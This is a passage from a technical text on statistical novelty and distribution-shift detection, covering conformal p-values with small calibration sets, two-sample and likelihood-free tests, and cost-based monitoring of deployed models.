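The floor of $1/(n+1)$ is a much greater obstacle here than in a single test. At least $k$ inputs must have p-values of at most $\alpha k/m$, so the procedure can flag something only if

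$$k\ge\frac{m}{\alpha(n+1)}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, an FDR of 10% and 99 calibration examples, the procedure flags either at least 100 inputs or none. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 are novel. Even if the score ranks all ten above every familiar input, the procedure will almost certainly flag nothing. About ten familiar inputs will also exceed all 99 calibration scores, so only about 20 inputs will have the smallest possible p-value, far short of the 100 needed. To be able to flag just one input, the procedure would need at least 9,999 calibration examples.

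FDR control also holds only on average. The table shows results from Bates and colleagues' experiments, where the target FDR was 20%. The middle column gives the level that the FDR exceeded in one in ten random splits of the data into training and calibration sets. The last two columns give the average power with ordinary p-values and with the enlarged ones.

| Dataset | FDR, worst tenth of splits | Power, ordinary | Power, enlarged |
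|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

The enlarged p-values brought the figures in the middle column down to about 20% or less. The detector lost almost no power where it was already good, but lost most of its power where it was mediocre.

Even for a fixed calibration set, the share of false alarms in one batch can differ from its expected value. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) therefore gives an upper bound on the actual share. The joint distribution of familiar inputs' p-values depends only on how their scores rank against the calibration scores, so one can simulate it with uniform random numbers without knowing anything about the data. The resulting bound holds at every threshold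 at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%, so a user may look at the results before choosing a threshold.

### Randomising the p-value

One way around the floor is to add a random number. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, analyse p-values of the form

$$q(x)=\frac{A+U}{n+1},$$

where $A$ is the number of calibration scores above the new one and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This formula assumes no ties, and a similar one covers them. For a familiar input, $q(x)$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a test at any level has exactly the stated false alarm rate on average.

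Deng and Fu compared the two p-values on familiar inputs from $N(0,1)$ and novel ones from $N(1.5,1)$, with a fresh calibration set for each of 4,000 trials. The table shows the power of each, and of a test that uses the true distribution of familiar inputs.

| Calibration examples | Test | Ordinary | Randomised | Known distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 0% | 12.5% | 20.3% |
| 50 | 5% | 37.4% | 41.9% | 44.4% |
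| 500 | 1% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.9% |
| 500 | 5% | 43.7% | 43.8% | 44.0% |

Randomising recovers much of the lost power with 50 calibration examples but makes little difference with 500. At the 1% level, however, the gain comes from flagging inputs partly by chance. With 50 examples, the test flags an input only if its score exceeds all 50 calibration scores and the random draw $U$ is at most 0.51. Two identical scans that meet the first condition could therefore get different decisions.

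The uncertainty from the calibration set remains. If a share $s$ of familiar inputs would score higher than a given input, its randomised p-value has variance

$$\frac{n\,s(1-s)+\tfrac1{12}}{(n+1)^2}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of calibration examples and the $\tfrac1{12}$ from the random number. With $n=50$ and $s=5\%$, the standard deviation is 3.1 percentage points, and the choice of calibration examples accounts for 97% of the variance. Deng and Fu conclude that randomising is not generally a substitute for a larger calibration set.

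The random numbers also have to be independent of the scores. Giving the smallest random numbers to the inputs with the highest scores can ruin the guarantee. In one simulation, Deng and Fu tested 1,000 inputs, half of them novel, against 19 calibration examples at a target FDR of 5%. All the novel inputs scored just above the 97th percentile of familiar scores. The FDR was 2.5% with independent random numbers but 30.6% with sorted ones, because the highest scores belonged to familiar inputs.

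### When new inputs differ from the calibration set

Conformal p-values require no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but they do assume that the calibration inputs and new familiar inputs are exchangeable. If this assumption fails, collecting more data will not fix the problem. In the physics study, the calibration inputs came from a slightly different distribution than the new familiar inputs. A test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of about 8.7%, which stayed flat as the calibration set grew a thousandfold.

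Giving more weight to the calibration examples that best represent the new conditions brought the rate back to 5%, but the weighted test needed roughly twice as many examples to reach the same smallest p-value. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) explains that the smallest weighted p-value is the new input's share of the total weight. If 99 calibration examples together weigh only 19 times as much as the new input, the floor is 5% instead of 1%. Randomising removes this floor too, but the p-value becomes noisier as the new input's share grows.

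Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, studied this problem in factory inspection, where a new product may come with only a few pictures of intact items. They fitted a detector to features from a pre-trained network, using four or eight pictures per product. To get calibration scores, they left out each picture in turn, refitted the detector to the others and scored the one left out. The smallest possible p-value is then $1/5$ with four pictures and $1/9$ with eight, so a test at the 10% level or below never raises an alarm.

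With four calibration pictures and a nominal false alarm rate of 20%, the actual rate depended on the products and on how the test pictures differed from the clean calibration pictures. When the researchers added random noise to the test pictures, the rate was 34.1% on the 15 products in the MVTec dataset and 13.3% on the 12 products in another dataset, VisA. With eight calibration pictures, the MVTec rate fell to 28.1%, but the level actually in use also fell, from 20% to 11.1%, because eight pictures don't allow a level of exactly 20%. The false alarm rate therefore rose from 1.7 to 2.5 times the level in use.

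Pictures of other products could supply more calibration data, but a threshold that works for those products may not work for a new one. Suppose the detector raises no false alarms on any of $n$ products. If there is a share $s$ of all products for which it would raise a false alarm on every intact item, a sample of $n$ products includes none of them with probability $(1-s)^n$. Ruling out a false alarm rate above $\alpha$ with 95% confidence therefore requires $(1-\alpha)^n\le0.05$, the same calculation that gave 59 calibration examples earlier. Thai and Nguyen prove that no deterministic bound that holds for every distribution can require fewer products.

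| False alarm rate to certify | Fewest products for any such bound | Fewest for Thai and Nguyen's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 60 |
| 10% | 29 | 240 |
| 5% | 59 | 958 |

Their procedure needs more products because it uses a looser inequality and allows for several comparisons. It also reserves some products for scaling the scores and proposing thresholds, which left three or four for certification. It therefore set no usable threshold in any of the 960 configurations they tried. Four products with no false alarms would give at most 59% confidence that the false-alarm rate is 20% or lower.

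Counting pictures instead of products gave between 72 and 191 units from the same data, and the procedure found a usable threshold in 37% to 60% of cases. Those thresholds apply to new pictures from the same mixture of products as the archive. More pictures of the same products provide little information about a product the designer has never seen. By the same reasoning, a hospital that wants a threshold to hold on a new scanner should count scanners rather than scans.

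The calculation applies to guarantees that make no distributional assumptions, and a method that models how products vary could require fewer products. Pooling the other products' scores gives no guarantee but worked tolerably in practice. With a target of 5%, the false alarm rate averaged 7.5% within MVTec, 6.0% within VisA and 2.8% when MVTec scores set the threshold for VisA products.

### Dividing scarce data between fitting and calibration

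Every example in the calibration set is one fewer for fitting the score. The number needed for calibration depends on the false alarm rate and the precision required, while the number needed for fitting a covariance matrix depends on the number of features. Suppose a designer has 1,000 examples with 512 Gaussian features. Using them all to fit a Mahalanobis detector multiplies the separation of a small shift by $\sqrt{1-512/1000}$, or 0.70. Holding out 99, enough for a valid 1% test, lowers this factor only to 0.66. Holding out half would leave 500 examples, too few for the estimated covariance matrix to be invertible.

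Some methods divide the data further. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes a method that improves power by using side information, such as the time or place of each input. Besides the training and calibration sets, the method needs a third set of familiar examples as large as the batch of new inputs. Testing 1,000 inputs requires another 1,000 familiar examples, which rules the method out when data are scarce.

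Full conformal testing avoids the split. It adds the new input to all $n$ familiar examples, fits the detector to the $n+1$ inputs, and ranks the new input's score among all $n+1$ scores. If the fitting method ignores the order of the inputs, the scores are exchangeable and the earlier proof applies unchanged. This method requires refitting the detector for every new input, which takes little compute for a covariance matrix but is impractical for a large network.

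Again, a valid test may have little power. If the designer uses a pseudo-inverse and $n$ is no larger than the number of features, all $n+1$ inputs normally lie at exactly the same Mahalanobis distance from their mean. Every score then ties, so the p-value is 1 and the test never flags anything. Shrinkage breaks the ties, and the test remains valid as long as the rule for choosing the amount of shrinkage treats all $n+1$ inputs alike.

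Cross-conformal methods divide the familiar examples into, say, ten parts and fit the detector ten times, leaving out a different part each time. Every example then gets a score from a detector that was fitted without it, so all the examples can be used for both fitting and calibration. Leave-one-out calibration is the extreme case, with only one example in each part. In *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024) tested such methods with a range of detectors and datasets, and found them a practical compromise between the efficient use of data in full conformal testing and the speed of a single split.

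The simple proof no longer covers these methods. In Thai and Nguyen's leave-one-out version with four pictures, each calibration score comes from a detector fitted to three pictures, while a new input's score comes from one fitted to all four. The scores are therefore not exchangeable even when the pictures are. On clean MVTec pictures, the false alarm rate was 21.2% against a nominal 20%. Scoring the new inputs with the same three-picture detectors removed the mismatch but raised the rate to 25.7%, so the mismatch had been lowering the rate. Bates and colleagues' enlarged p-values also need independent calibration scores, which a single split provides but overlapping fits don't.

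## Testing a group of inputs without estimating their density

A conformal p-value tests one input at a time, so with three familiar examples it can never fall below 25%. Sometimes it is enough to test a group of inputs together, which is easier. For example, a hospital with a new scanner may only need to know whether the new machine's scans as a group follow a different distribution from the training scans, without deciding which individual scans are novel.

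The two questions differ most when the distributions overlap heavily. Suppose familiar inputs follow $N(0,1)$ and novel ones follow $N(0.5,1)$. The best single-input test with a 5% false alarm rate catches 13% of novel inputs. But the average of 50 novel inputs has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a test on the average with the same false alarm rate detects the change 97% of the time.

### Comparing two samples

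That calculation used the exact distribution of familiar inputs. A two-sample test instead uses a sample of familiar inputs and checks whether it comes from the same distribution as the new sample. The simplest version, a permutation test, shuffles the data between the two groups. Suppose three familiar inputs have the values 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1 on some feature, and three new ones have 2.0, 2.4 and 3.1. If all six came from one distribution, each of the 20 ways to divide them into two groups of three would be equally likely. Only one puts the three highest values in the new group, so a test for an increase has a p-value of 5%. The permutation test relies on the same exchangeability argument as conformal p-values and is valid for any distribution.

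The test works without a density estimate because it needs only one average, while a density estimate has to be accurate at every point. The random error of an average over $m$ inputs shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, however many features the inputs have. But the designer has to choose which quantity to average, and comparing averages misses a change that only widens that quantity's distribution.

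Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared tests that look for broader changes. One uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\left[k(X,X')\right]+\mathbb E\left[k(Y,Y')\right]-2\,\mathbb E\left[k(X,Y)\right],$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are familiar inputs, $Y$ and $Y'$ are new ones, and $k$ measures similarity, for example $k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\sigma}$. It compares the similarity within each group to the similarity between groups. With this $k$, it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

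Another test trains a classifier on half of the data to tell familiar inputs from new ones, then measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two distributions are the same, the classifier should do no better than chance. With 1,000 held-out inputs, 527 correct answers are enough to reject the hypothesis that they are the same at the 5% level. An accuracy of 53% over 1,000 inputs is therefore good evidence of a change, even though a classifier that accurate is almost useless for judging a single input.

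In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) applied such tests to photographs of the retina. Each new group contained only one kind of patient or image from the familiar data, such as patients with other eye diseases. They consider single-input detectors unsuitable because no single image in such a group is unusual. The change can still reduce accuracy. A network that graded diabetic eye disease with 86.8% accuracy overall reached only 84.3% on patients with other eye diseases. The table gives the power of the classifier test at the 5% level.

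| Images in each group | Lowest quality grade only | Other eye diseases only | Women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 68% | 7% |
| 30 | 73% | 100% | 28% |
| 50 | 86% | 100% | 58% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 78% |

These group sizes don't count the images used to train the classifier, thousands of which came from the new distribution. With 1% of the training images, the test still detected the change in quality 72% of the time when given groups of 100 images.

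The need for training images may also explain a disagreement about which test is best. Rabanser and colleagues had the most success comparing an existing classifier's outputs on the two groups. Koch and colleagues found that method much less reliable than training a new classifier. But Rabanser and colleagues trained their new classifier on half of each new sample, which sometimes contained only ten images.

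### Likelihood-free hypothesis testing

Gerber and Polyanskiy worked out how much data a group test needs when the designer has examples from both distributions. The test takes $n$ examples from a distribution $P$, $n$ from another distribution $Q$, and $m$ new inputs that all come from one of the two, and must determine which one. $P$ and $Q$ are at least $\varepsilon$ apart in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. The total variation is also the most by which a single-input test's power can exceed its false alarm rate. At a distance of exactly 0.1, a single-input test with a 5% false alarm rate catches at most 15% of inputs from $Q$.

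Ignoring constants, a reliable test exists for every such pair of smooth densities exactly when

$$m\ge\frac1{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n\ge G,\qquad nm\ge G^2.$$

Here $G$ is the goodness-of-fit sample size. It is the number of inputs needed to tell whether they come from one exactly known distribution or from some unspecified distribution at least $\varepsilon$ away. For densities of smoothness $b$ in $d$ dimensions,

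$$G=\varepsilon^{-(2b+d/2)/b},$$

while estimating a density to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-(2b+d)/b}=\varepsilon^2G^2$ examples, in line with the minimax rate.

With eight dimensions, smoothness 2 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, density estimation requires about 1,000,000 examples and $G$ is about 10,000. The number of examples the test requires then depends on the size of the new group.

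| New inputs ($m$) | Examples from each distribution ($n$) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 or more | 10,000 |

With the smallest possible group, the test needs as many examples as density estimation. With a group of 10,000 inputs, it needs a hundredth as many, which is far too few to estimate either density to within 0.1.

A simplified version of their test shows how this is possible. It divides the space into 10,000 cells, about three along each dimension. Suppose $P$ gives half of the cells 10% more than the average probability and the other half 10% less, and $Q$ does the reverse. With 10,000 examples from each distribution, a cell contains about one example from each, so its estimated probability is typically wrong by 100%, ten times the 10% deviation the test is meant to detect.

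The test counts matches across all cells, where a match is a pair of a new input and an example that share a cell. If 10,000 new inputs come from $P$, they have about 10,100 matches with the examples from $P$ and 9,900 with those from $Q$. The difference of 200 has a standard deviation of about 140, so choosing the distribution with more matches is correct about 92% of the time. For $K$ cells, the expected difference is $2\varepsilon^2mn/K$ and its standard deviation is roughly $\sqrt{2mn/K}$. Both depend on the product $mn$, so more new inputs can make up for fewer examples.

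New inputs and examples can replace each other only up to a point. With 100 new inputs, even a designer who knew both distributions exactly would choose wrongly about 16% of the time. This is why the condition $m\ge1/\varepsilon^2$ is needed.

The theory describes the worst pair of distributions, so the trade-off might not occur in practice. Gerber, Polyanskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*, found the trade-off when they used learned kernels to detect simulated collisions that produce a Higgs boson and to detect computer-generated pictures mixed into CIFAR-10, both real tasks.

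### When there are no examples of the alternative

*Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) uses the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson as an example of a classifier test. Physicists simulated collisions with and without the particle, trained a classifier on the simulations, and counted how many real collisions it assigned to the Higgs class.

A novelty detector usually has no examples from $Q$. The theory also assumes that the whole group comes from one distribution and that both densities have a known degree of smoothness. A designer can arrange for a group to come from one distribution by grouping scans from the same machine, but can hardly check the smoothness assumption.

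A two-sample test needs no examples from $Q$, but extra familiar examples cannot make up for a group that is too small. For smooth densities, the familiar sample and the new one must each contain at least about $G$ inputs, which is 10,000 in the eight-dimensional example. A group of 100 would not be enough in the worst case, even if the designer knew the familiar density exactly. Still, 10,000 familiar examples is a hundredth of what density estimation requires. *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* (2020) shows that a permutation test can achieve this rate while keeping its guarantee on false alarms.

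Despite this saving, the test still suffers from the curse of dimensionality, as Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016) show in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*. With the same smoothness and $\varepsilon$, $G$ rises to ten million in 20 dimensions and $10^{130}$ in 512. They also show that a test can do better if the data have a low intrinsic dimension.

These figures apply to a test that must detect every possible change of a given size, including a 10% pattern scattered over thousands of cells. Many real changes are simpler. Koch and colleagues needed only 30 retinal images to detect other eye diseases, because their classifier had learned which features to compare.

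### Testing for harm

Given enough data, a two-sample test will detect any change in the features it compares, including changes that do no harm. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, test a robot's performance instead of its inputs. Each run in an environment has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for failing to grasp an object. They call new environments out-of-distribution only if the robot's expected cost is higher there than in training.

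Training supplies a guaranteed limit on the expected cost in familiar environments. Farid and colleagues start with a probability distribution over possible control policies, adjust it using $N$ training environments, and draw one policy from the result. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's expected cost is at most its average training cost plus the margin

$$\sqrt{\frac{D+\ln\left(2\sqrt N/(\delta/2)^3\right)}{2N}},$$

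where $D$ measures how far training moved the distribution over policies. This is a PAC-Bayes bound, and it requires no density estimate for the environments. If the robot's average cost over $n$ new environments exceeds the limit by $\tau$, the p-value for the hypothesis that its expected cost has not risen is at most

$$e^{-2n\tau^2},$$

provided that the limit holds.

In the grasping experiment, a robot arm learned from 500 simulated mugs, with a limit of 0.1 on its expected cost. For example, three failures in four attempts would give a p-value of at most $e^{-2\cdot4\cdot0.65^2}$, or 3.4%. When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, the test detected the change after four attempts in simulation and three with a real arm.

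They also flew a drone past obstacles, ten times in each setting. The test raised no alarm when there were fewer obstacles, and the evidence fell short of significance when the gaps were narrower. It raised an alarm when a fan at full strength blew air at about five metres per second. The drone's policy took only a depth image as input, which does not show wind, so a detector that relied on the policy's output would have missed the change.

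The test is designed to ignore harmless changes. In one simulation, the obstacles followed a new distribution but the expected cost hardly changed. A detector using the top predicted probability flagged every group of ten environments, while the cost-based tests flagged 0.1% of them. The cost-based tests would also be unlikely to flag a new scanner that changed the images but not the diagnoses.

The test also misses some harmful changes. If the true cost in training is 0.05 and the guaranteed limit is 0.1, a rise to 0.09 is very unlikely to trigger an alarm, however many trials there are. When training data are scarce, the margin is larger, so the test can miss larger increases. With $\delta=1\%$, the margin is at least 0.31 for 100 training environments and at least 0.03 for 10,000. For 500 it is at least 0.14, which is already above the limit of 0.1 for the mugs, so that limit may be rounded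 or come from a tighter version of the bound.

A robot can often measure its own failures, but finding a classifier's errors requires true labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of true labels needed by combining a few of them with another model's predicted labels.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) use no labels for the new inputs. They study prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which are foundation models for tables. A PFN takes labelled examples as part of its input and predicts labels for new rows without retraining. If the new rows follow a different distribution from the examples, its accuracy can fall without warning.

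The monitor CALD takes a batch of 128 new rows and a small set of familiar rows with known labels. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to label the familiar rows correctly and to give the new rows labels that differ from its original predictions. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, these goals conflict, and the error on the familiar rows stays high. If the new rows are different enough, the network can do both, and the error falls. CALD first runs this procedure on 50 familiar batches, then raises an alarm if the error for the new batch is below the 5th percentile of the errors for those batches. With settings fixed in advance, the false alarm rate is at most $5\%+1/51$, or about 7%.

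Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets. They count a shift as harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than 4.8 points, which happened in seven of the datasets. The table shows the average alarm rate for those seven and for the other seven, with CALD running on a network called TabICL.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD | 95% | 43% |
| Top predicted probability | 95% | 55% |
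| MMD two-sample test | 94% | 83% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 87% |

The MMD test checks only whether the distributions differ, and they did, so its alarms in the last column are correct. CALD was better at separating harmful shifts from harmless ones, but its advantage over the top predicted probability was modest. That advantage also depends on the network. With a different network, TabPFN, CALD caught only 77% of the harmful shifts. Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate for each dataset using known out-of-distribution data, but they report similar average performance with a fixed rate.

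They also explain why a monitor of this kind can't track harm perfectly. A shift among inputs that the model gets right can change the features a lot without affecting accuracy, and CALD may still respond to it. Their proof that a shift lowers the error on familiar rows covers only severe shifts, and its condition held on none of the ten datasets where they checked it.

### Delay and rare novelties

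A group test can't raise an alarm until the group is complete, and the system keeps working in the meantime. For CALD the wait is 128 rows. For the robot arm it was only three or four attempts, but most of them had to fail first. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs to avoid waiting for failures. Their method also assumes a fixed batch of trials, whereas Zhang and colleagues monitor the error rate continuously, with a bound that stays valid however often the user checks it.

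An alarm about a group of inputs doesn't show which of them are out-of-distribution, a limit that Rabanser and colleagues note in their own tests. But a classifier test can rank the new inputs by how strongly they differ from familiar ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that someone label the highest-ranked inputs and check the model's accuracy on them to see whether the shift is harmful.

Mixing familiar inputs into the group also weakens the evidence quickly. If only a share $s$ of the group is novel, its average moves $s$ times as far, so the test needs about $1/s^2$ times as many inputs for the same power. In the example with novel inputs from $N(0.5,1)$, 50 inputs gave a power of 97%. If only a tenth of the group were novel, the test would need about 5,000. Gerber and colleagues prove that the number of new inputs their kernel test needs must also grow as $1/s^2$.

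When novel inputs are rarer still, counting extreme scores can work better than averaging. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) analyses John Tukey's idea of counting the p-values below some level and checking whether there are more than expected by chance. The method repeats this over a range of levels and uses the most significant result.

Suppose 9,950 of 10,000 scores follow $N(0,1)$ and the other 50, from novel inputs, follow $N(2,1)$. A test of the average score at the 5% level detects the novel inputs 26% of the time. Another test counts the scores above 3. The expected count is about 13.5 if all the inputs are familiar and 21.4 with the 50 novel ones. Raising an alarm at a count of 21 or more detects the novel inputs 56% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 3.5%. Donoho and Jin show that tests based on sums or averages lose their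 power once the novel share of $m$ inputs falls well below $1/\sqrt m$, which is 1% here. The rarest novel inputs are detectable only if their scores are extreme.

A single-input test is therefore better for detecting one novel input among familiar ones. If 99 inputs follow $N(0,1)$ and one follows $N(3,1)$, the expected average rises by 0.03, while its standard deviation is 0.1. A 5% test on the average raises an alarm only 9% of the time, compared with 5% when all 100 inputs are familiar. A 5% test on each input flags the novel one 91% of the time, but it also flags about five of the familiar ones.
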